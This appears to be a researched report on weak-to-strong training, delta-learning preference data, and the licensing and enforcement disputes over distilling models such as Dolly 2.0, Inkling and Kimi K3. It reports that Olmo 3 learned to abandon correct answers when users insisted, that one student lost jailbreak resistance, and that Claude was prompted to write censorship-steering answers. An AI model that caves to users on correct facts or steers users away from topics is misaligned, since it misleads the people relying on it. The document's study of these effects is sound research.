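If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so with the same supervisor, a student at 61.2% and a ceiling of 62% also give 0.6.

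### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The researchers used 22 language tasks, which they turned into yes-or-no questions, and a set of chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move. The third kind of task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to alignment. It is the part of RLHF that predicts people's preferences, and here the model had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer.

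| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
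| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margins varied widely. In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap under the same supervisor, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. In reward modelling, the extra training on conversations raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. That share reached 30% to 40% only when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they found by checking against correct labels that a developer in the situation they were simulating would not have.

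Burns and colleagues think a large model can beat its weaker supervisor because it has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that weak feedback can draw out knowledge the strong model already has. The gains therefore come from more than averaging out a teacher's random errors, which is how chess models outplayed the players they learned from.

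### Letting the student disagree

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly also copies the supervisor's mistakes. In the example above, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If the student keeps all the supervisor's right answers, it corrects 12 of the 40 mistakes and repeats 28. Burns and colleagues found this kind of copying in all three tasks. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as the student began to fit the errors, before it had seen all the data once.

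To reduce the copying, they changed the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer.

The student's own answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. If the student only imitates the supervisor, its target is 0.3, and training pushes it towards "no". With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still favours "yes" with slightly less confidence. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had more influence at the start.

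With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the term strengthens a student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong. It helps when the student is much more capable than its supervisor, and smaller students did slightly worse with it. The method also sets the cut-off so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers and the developer knows roughly how common each one is.

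### How far the result carries

OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization* (2023) described the method as a proof of concept with important limitations. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and the confidence term, GPT-4 performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. It far outperformed its supervisor, but the method would have been a poor way to train GPT-4.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their set-up may be too easy. The first is that a small model's errors may be much harder to copy than human errors. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's errors are strange and hard to predict. But a very capable model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so training it on people's judgements might teach it to predict what a person would say, including when that person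 is wrong.

The second is that pretraining text already contains examples of people doing these tasks well. A model that can do something no person has written about may be harder to train with weak labels. As a partial test, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer vision model that had never seen image labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

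Ye and Benton used the same measure for short stories and research plans, which have no answer key. When an uncorrected proxy graded the work, the students recovered less than half of the possible gain. Even that figure is optimistic, because the grader was as strong as the student and Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to find the point just before training began to do harm. Training on the expert's scores eventually made the students' work repetitive, so the researchers also had to choose the ceiling by hand.

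### A judge with 125 million parameters

A weak teacher may do better if it only has to choose between answers. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested this with OPT-125M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as their smallest student. They took about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless answer. They trained the small model on some of the pairs with the human labels, then had it choose the better answer in the rest. Finally, they trained larger students on those choices and compared them with students trained on the human labels for the same pairs.

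A separate reward model scored the small model's students as high as the others or higher. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it picked each group's answers about half the time. Supervisors with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same results as the small one. In some cases the small model supervised better than GPT-4, which had instructions but no training on the human labels.

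This seems much more encouraging than the 10% that Burns and colleagues recovered in reward modelling, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted how often the student correctly predicted a person's choice, while Tao and Li scored the answers their students wrote. Human labels are also noisy. When the small model disagreed with a crowd worker, its choice was the better answer nearly half the time, so its labels on those pairs were almost as good as the human ones.

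The results may also show that the students didn't need very accurate labels, since a supervisor 64 times larger made so little difference. Because the small model's judgement came from people, the method still needs human labels, though a developer has to buy fewer of them.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had weak models write the answers and used no judge. Their training data consists of pairs in which the larger of two small models wrote the preferred answer and the smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The student learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

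−ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the student's probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as the student raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. It contains no term for how good the chosen answer is, so the pair can be useful even if the student could already write a better answer than either.

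A small experiment with bold headings shows the effect. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. But when the researchers trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1 and turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1. The student had learned to add headings, but the pairs did not set a limit.

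For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model partway through its training. Its developers had continued training it on preference data built from much larger models' answers, which GPT-4o scored for about $10,000. Geng's team kept the prompts but replaced the rest of that data with about 265,000 pairs from small models. The results are averages over 11 tests.

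| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, with large models and GPT-4o | not given | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data, and generating its answers took about 6% of the computing. But it isn't a clear case of a weak teacher, because the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers matched the student on average and far outscored it in competition mathematics, 63.1% to 31.2%. The Qwen 1.5B row is a better test because that model scored 10 points below the student on school mathematics problems, yet the student still rose from 76.0% to 79.8% on them.

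All of these students had some help from strong teachers, since Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from people and from models such as GPT-4o. Another experiment is closer to a leading developer's situation. In it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered the score to 62.7. A developer can therefore get some signal from its own models, but the gain in this case was less than half a point.

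### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Picture each model as an arrow of length 1, and a perfect model as another such arrow. The more accurate a model is, the more closely its arrow lines up with the perfect one. Training on pairs moves the student in the direction

(better teacher's arrow) − (worse teacher's arrow).

A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a component of 0.59 along the perfect arrow, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.31. The difference is 0.28 in the right direction, even for a student that is already right 80% of the time. The difference also includes the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own, so they seldom make the student's errors worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs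 of teachers would improve the student.

Real models learn from much the same web pages, so their errors are probably correlated. The size of the quality gap between the two models also matters. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, students improved more as the gap widened to about half a point on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Training a student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so good that the student learned to avoid good behaviour.

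Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general weakness. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates them predicts which answer is preferred. For a habit that appears in a share c of the chosen answers and r of the rejected ones, a guess based on the habit alone is right with probability

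1/2 + |c − r|/2.

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, looking only for headings identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. The student can lower its loss by learning to write headings, and more data from the same two models doesn't fix this. With many models, the model that uses more headings isn't always the preferred one, so the shortcut is less reliable.

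In their tests, six students all improved on average with preference data from many models, ranked by a judge. With a single Qwen3 pair, half got worse, and the rest stayed level or improved much less. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most students. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost 0.1 on average from single pairs. Geng and colleagues had reported a 5-point gain for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The two studies used different students, prompts, pairs and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

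### Olmo 3 and the habit of giving way

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the idea for its open model Olmo 3, but used a strong model for the better answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), more supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning of Qwen3-32B made the reasoning version of the model worse, a sign that it had little left to gain from imitation. Pairing the same kind of answers with much worse ones made them useful again, so distillation can continue by using the difference between answers after imitation stops working.

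*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, almost all of which is distilled from outside models. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. GPT-4.1 selected another 125,000 pairs from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 more pairs came from longer conversations.

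The researchers asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a user insist that the answer was wrong. Before the preference stage, the model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time. Afterwards it did so 32% of the time, and the later reinforcement learning didn't change this much. The Qwen3 pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while the pairs GPT-4.1 selected produced less than half of the full increase.

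The larger Qwen3 model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the student learned that difference along with the difference in quality. In 15 further experiments with other pairs of models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Yet the researchers found no example in the data of an assistant abandoning a correct answer. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those both answers did as the user asked. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious answer pairs had little effect.

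As with the owl-loving teachers, someone reading the training data would not have found the trait. But this trait passed from Qwen models to an OLMo model, whereas preferences hidden in number sequences hardly passed between unrelated models. This may be because ordinary answers contain much more that any model can learn from, such as tone and readiness to comply.

### Questions without an answer key

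Burns and colleagues could calculate how much of the gap the student recovered only because they had correct labels to train the ceiling model. Four of their 22 language tasks were about ethics, but even those had correct labels. People may not agree on when an assistant should refuse, and without agreed answers a developer can't train a ceiling model for comparison. In reward modelling, the "correct" labels were the raters' choices, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have learned to predict those choices.

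The confidence term is also harder to justify for such questions. A large model that confidently contradicts a small one about science is probably right. But if it confidently refuses a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, its confidence may only reflect how often similar refusals appear in its pretraining text.

Delta learning needs no answer key, but it assumes the larger model's answer is better. This is a fair assumption for general quality, and GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs that Geng and colleagues checked. It is less reliable for safety. Their best student refused harmful requests as often as before, but its score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers think this happened because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5-billion-parameter one,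 so the student learned to prefer the weaker model's behavior in this area. Training on the original Tülu data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so part of the fall may come from the prompts.

When Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen3 pairs and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the smaller model's answers, Olmo 3 gave up correct answers only 0.6% of the time. A developer can use the difference between two weak models if it knows which one behaves better, but it has to learn which from another source, such as human ratings or written principles. Choosing a pair for one trait also affects other traits. In the Llama experiment, the student that learned to prefer its smaller sibling's answers scored lower on average than before.

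## Dolly 2.0 and Inkling: contract terms on a teacher's outputs

Whether a developer may sell a distilled model depends partly on the contract it accepted to use the teacher. In March 2023 the American software company Databricks released an assistant called Dolly, and people immediately asked if they could use it commercially. Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023) gave the answer as "probably not!" Training cost only $30, but it used examples that the Alpaca group had bought from OpenAI, whose terms forbid using its outputs to build competing models. Databricks believed every well-known open assistant of the time had the same problem.

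Databricks therefore had its own employees write a replacement. More than 5,000 of them produced 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers in March and April 2023, slightly more demonstrations than OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes how management turned the work into a kind of game, in which employees also improved each other's entries. The set was less than a third the size of Alpaca's, and if each pair took 15 minutes, it required 3,750 hours of paid time.

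Databricks fine-tuned an open 12-billion-parameter base model on the new data and called the result Dolly 2.0. It also published the data for anyone to use, including commercially. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Reuters he hoped other companies would use it to build their own systems, possibly with Databricks' products, as ThePrint reported.

The employees brought their own bias. Ghodsi said they worked in 40 countries but were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians. Dolly 2.0 also wasn't trained on the outputs of a cautious teacher. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 had become less toxic than their base models, but Dolly's documentation warned that it might produce "objectionable content" because its base model had learned from unfiltered web text. Ghodsi thought this risk mattered less to business customers with narrow tasks.

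### What the terms allow

OpenAI has kept its ban since then. Its *Business terms* (2023) forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with some exceptions. The *Services Agreement* has a similar clause and makes business customers responsible for their users' compliance. Individual users accept the same ban, including in the *Europe Terms of Use*. They also agree not to extract outputs automatically, so using a script to collect thousands of ChatGPT answers breaks the terms even before any training.

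The ban covers competing models, not all commercial use, a distinction that press reports on Dolly tended to omit. A general assistant clearly competes with ChatGPT, and a program that sorts a company's invoices probably doesn't. It is harder to say whether a specialised coding model does.

An open model has no such contract attached to each answer. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K2.5, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) invites researchers and developers to "explore, refine, and deploy" it. A developer can run the model on its own machines, without an account that the provider could close. The licence that comes with the weights determines what the developer may do with the answers.

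| Material | Date of terms or release | Position on training other models |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0's data | April 2023 | Any use, including commercial, under a share-alike licence |
| OpenAI's outputs, business customers | November 2023 | No competing models, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's outputs, individual users | January 2026 | No competing models |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Open weights, for developers to refine and deploy |

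### From the account holder to the downloader

Stanford had an account with OpenAI, but Databricks only downloaded a file that Stanford had published. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) discusses how the law might apply to someone in Databricks' position. It treats OpenAI's terms as a contract rather than a copyright licence. A contract ordinarily binds only the parties who accept it, so someone who did not generate the data may not be bound.

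Even the publisher's position is unclear. Publishing a dataset does not compete with OpenAI, but the publisher can foresee that someone else will use it to build a competitor. OpenAI might therefore argue that publishing it breaches the contract.

OpenAI would need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract, such as copyright infringement, to sue the downloader. American law can hold people liable for infringement they did not commit directly, but Mahari and colleagues say this would depend above all on whether OpenAI has a copyright interest in its outputs, which they leave open. OpenAI's terms may weaken such a claim. Under the version for individuals in force since January 2026, tracked in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, OpenAI assigns its rights in an output to the user. Any copyright in the output would then belong to the user, who has only promised not to use the text in certain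 ways. Alpaca's answers date from 2023 and came through OpenAI's paid interface, so this reasoning may not cover them. OpenAI could also sue for unfair competition or misappropriation, which Mahari and colleagues mention but do not assess.

The dataset's publisher can add its own restriction. Stanford allowed only academic use of Alpaca. Databricks reused Alpaca's samples for the first Dolly, and Willison, in *Hello Dolly*, called them "license-encumbered". Mahari and colleagues assume that dataset makers own a copyright in whatever they add, such as annotations. American law may also protect a dataset as a compilation, and the European Union gives database makers separate rights.

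A developer that ignores such a licence could plead fair use, the American exception for some unauthorised copying. Mahari and colleagues think this defence is less likely to work for training on a fine-tuning dataset than for training on a novel. A court considers whether the copy serves the same purpose as the original, and fine-tuning datasets are made only to train models, whereas novels are written to be read. A company that trained a product on Alpaca's data might therefore have faced more legal risk from Stanford's licence than from OpenAI's terms, if Stanford's copyright covered text written by a model.

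It is also unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. This matters for Dolly 2.0's data too, because its share-alike licence requires anyone who distributes an adaptation to use the same licence. If a model fine-tuned on the 15,000 pairs is an adaptation, a company could not sell it under stricter terms. Databricks says the data is suitable for commercial use, but that does not settle what a buyer of such a model could demand.

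### Labels that went missing

People who download a dataset can follow its restrictions only if they know about them. Mahari and colleagues traced the terms authors had set for 1,858 fine-tuning datasets, including Alpaca's and LIMA's, then compared them with the labels on three popular sites. They classed 432 as limited to non-commercial or academic use. The sites labelled those 432 as follows.

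| Site | Open to commercial use | No licence given | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Hugging Face therefore presented more than a quarter of the restricted datasets as free for commercial use. The researchers think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Across all 1,858 datasets, they report that labels were too permissive for 29% on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include restricted datasets with no label, which a careful company would probably avoid. Wrong labels are more dangerous because a developer who sees one has no reason to check the actual licence.

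The count of restricted datasets depends on the researchers' decision to class OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. They say it is disputed whether those terms bind third parties. About 12% of all the datasets, some 220, contained annotations from OpenAI's models. That is roughly half of the 432, although many of these may have had other restrictions too. If the ban doesn't bind third parties who use the data, some of the labels that the audit marks as wrong caused no legal harm.

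Some developers released models under licenses that didn't match the terms on their training data. WizardCoder's developers, for example, licensed it for commercial use after training it on OpenAI's outputs.

Developers who respect the restrictions have less varied data. Restricted datasets covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task, twice as many as commercial ones, and their answers were much longer. Nearly half of the restricted datasets contained model-written text, compared with less than 14% of the others. Restrictions also became more common as distillation spread, covering 61% of new datasets in 2023, up from an average of 20% in earlier years.

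This may help explain the demand for Dolly 2.0's data. The audit's table lists about 10 million downloads a month from Hugging Face for it, compared with 100,000 for Alpaca's, although a number as large as 10 million probably includes many automated downloads.

### Inkling's first lessons

By 2026 a developer that wanted a strong teacher without accepting OpenAI's terms could use an open model. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, that July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch but used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, in its "final training phase".

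The company describes a narrower role for the open models' synthetic data. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), it pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Training on the synthetic data was only the first step of post-training and used a small fraction of that stage's compute. Most of the compute went into reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero made. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* describes the same sequence.

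Inkling is therefore a mixed case, since the company made its own base model and most of the later training signal, but other developers' models provided the first examples of how to behave. Those examples could still have had a large influence despite their small share of compute, as LIMA and s1 each needed only about a thousand examples.

Thinking Machines Lab publishes scores for Inkling and Kimi K2.5 side by side. FORTRESS tests whether a model refuses requests related to weapons and violence while still answering harmless requests that resemble them.

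| Test (%) | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 46.0 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 63.8 | 51.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 95.9 | 98.3 |

The two models are close in mathematics and science, but Inkling is well ahead at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore start training on another model's answers and end up with quite different refusals. The table doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed, because Kimi K2.5 was only one of Inkling's teachers and the company hasn't published scores from before reinforcement learning. The company trained Inkling to follow its own specification of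 safe behaviour and to answer directly on topics that may be censored. It says that tests by the AI company Cognition found the model strongly resistant to censorship.

Inkling's official documentation does not mention Kimi's involvement. The page that lists the model's scores and Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* both mention synthetic data but name no teacher. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the latter. The company did name Kimi in its announcement, but a customer checking the origin of the model's data would have to know to look there.

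Cursor was slower to disclose its use of the same model. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in responses from Cursor's model Composer 2. A co-founder then admitted that the company had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The article cites this as proof that Americans distil Chinese models too. Inkling would be a better example, because Cursor continued training Kimi's weights instead of training a separate model on its answers.

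*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues from the example of Inkling that an American developer can lawfully learn from a Chinese open model but is prohibited from using GPT or Claude the same way. If Chinese developers have distilled American models without permission, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot, those models' abilities could reach American developers through China. An American developer would not break Anthropic's terms merely by using answers from Moonshot's Kimi, but it would still depend on Chinese companies and regulators to keep releasing strong models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access, though they had announced no final policy.

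### Enforcement so far

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that nobody had taken action against any of the smaller model builders. Academics and open-model developers in the United States had worried about the ban in 2022 and 2023, but this faded later in 2024. The ban still led Databricks to replace its data, and Mahari and colleagues mention a prominent Google researcher who resigned over concerns that the company had used OpenAI's outputs to train its chatbot Bard.

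Providers have recently complained about large Chinese developers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in breach of its terms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Google, describing similar attempts on Gemini, called distillation "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". This claim goes further than breach of contract, and its legal basis is uncertain. The Fudan article, which is critical of American policy, said in May 2026 that there was no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

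A contract is also hard to enforce against a foreign developer that uses resellers and false names, because the provider must first prove who held the account. OpenAI's terms send disputes with individual users to arbitration, which rarely creates a precedent for the courts.

The American government has begun to look for other means. In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, science adviser Michael Kratsios accepted that some distillation is legitimate, called for companies and agencies to share information about large-scale campaigns, and proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign groups behind them accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, along with bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, though a committee vote is only an early stage in making a law. According to the Fudan article, the State Department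 also told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Sanctions or export controls could apply whether or not a developer had accepted a provider's terms, but someone would still have to detect the distillation. Lambert thinks fully preventing it "seems almost impossible" as long as providers sell access to their best models, and that limits on chip sales would do far more to slow Chinese developers.

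### The accusers' own training data

Critics point out that the companies complaining of theft trained their models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly also reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over 20,000 songs, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese developers' conduct differed from their own, and none had replied by publication.

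Anthropic has defended its training on copyrighted works as fair use. It told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training analyses statistical relationships between words, has nothing to do with a work's expressive purpose, and doesn't prevent sales of the original. A distiller could make the same argument about statistical relationships, but it would be harder to argue that sales are unaffected, because a student that imitates Claude may well take customers from it.

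The two disputes also involve different rights. Authors own copyrights but usually have no contract with the developer that copies their books. A model provider may have to rely on its contract with customers, because it may not own copyright in the outputs they receive. One could therefore think that both groups have a fair complaint, or that the law protects only one of them.

In both disputes, how the developer got the material may matter more than the training itself. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but it let the authors' claims about acquiring and storing pirated copies go ahead. If another court reasoned the same way about distillation, it might treat answers collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts differently from answers a developer bought under its own name or downloaded from a public dataset.

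Sequoia wants providers to sell the right to train on their models' outputs. Verified companies in the United States and allied countries could pay to learn particular skills from models somewhat behind the best, subject to audits. Providers would withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. Unlike the human experts who already sell their answers, a provider would be helping its customers undercut it. Sequoia seems to expect some reluctance, since it also suggests the government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

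## Kimi K3 and the claim that it was distilled from Claude

Kimi K2.5's answers helped to train Inkling. American officials say that Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, trained its own models on Anthropic's Claude without permission. They made this accusation most forcefully about Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 and released with open weights later that month. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This design splits much of the network into small parts and runs only a few of them for each token, so the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time.

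Officials said Moonshot had distilled several American models, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about five weeks before K3. K3's scores are evidence of how close a student can come to one of the best models in the world, and of whether the teacher limits the student's performance, only if the officials are right.

### The exchanges Anthropic counted

The most detailed public evidence predates K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of these exchanges. Its prompts focused on coding, data analysis, images, and agents that use tools or operate a computer, and it later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

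Anthropic says it identified Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described the kinds of evidence it had but not the records themselves, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects how much text the exchanges might contain by assuming that each one used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company's exchanges.

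| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |

Lambert puts the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had 20 billion. Even if Moonshot's exchanges were as short as the average R1 sample, 5,355 tokens, they would total about 18 billion tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's student models.

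Much of that text may not have been useful for training. In agent work, files and program output from the user's side can make up a large part of each exchange. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work, since Anthropic didn't say whether the exchanges came through its API, its chat application or its coding tool. Lambert adds that much distillation consists of having a model clean and refine existing data, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

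If Anthropic's attribution is correct, Moonshot had enough of Claude's answers to build a large training set. The count doesn't show whether K3 learned from them. None of the answers came from Fable 5, which was not released until June.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those subjects. A student model can therefore learn a behaviour that its teacher doesn't normally show, if the developer asks the teacher to write examples of it.

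### What the officials said

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology" in a post on X. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had objected to the lack of evidence. The posts show what the administration believed, and perhaps what Anthropic had told it, but they contained nothing that outsiders could check.

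Two months later, in September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a fuller case in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, which they call the "critical core" of the companies' development work. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3 and used data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. They don't say how much data "significant" means, and it could be anything from a thousand well-chosen answers to ten billion tokens.

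The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled doesn't fit the dates they give. They say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and most of the 12 hadn't been released by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after even the period the agencies give.

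They may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept using both names. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 among the notable Chinese releases since R1. R1-0528, from May 2025, could have learned from Claude 3.7. V3.1, from August, could also have learned from Sonnet 4. Only V3.2, from the end of the year, came late enough to use Sonnet 4.5. The list includes few possible teachers for the original R1 beyond GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

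The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the December 2024 report on the first V3, and DeepSeek took any data from the Claude and GPT-5 models on the list after that.

Moonshot's list has oddities too. It includes the same Google model twice, as "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image". It also includes GPT-3, which would be a strange teacher for a company trying to catch up in 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download. Fable 5 is the only model on the list from 2026.

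These errors don't disprove the claim about Fable 5. The agencies may have seen private records from the companies and still compiled the list carelessly. But the list is not reliable enough to settle which model, if any, K3 was distilled from.

### Five weeks with Fable 5

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the officials by joking that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days and earned a Guinness World Record. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, puts Fable's launch on 9 June, 37 days before K3's. Even if Fable launched on 9 June, Moonshot would hardly have had time to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers and then finish its post-training.

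It could have used them later in the process. Fine-tuning can be very quick (s1's took 26 minutes), and so can collecting the answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The dates therefore rule out Fable 5 as the source of K3's basic knowledge, but it could still have influenced K3's behaviour.

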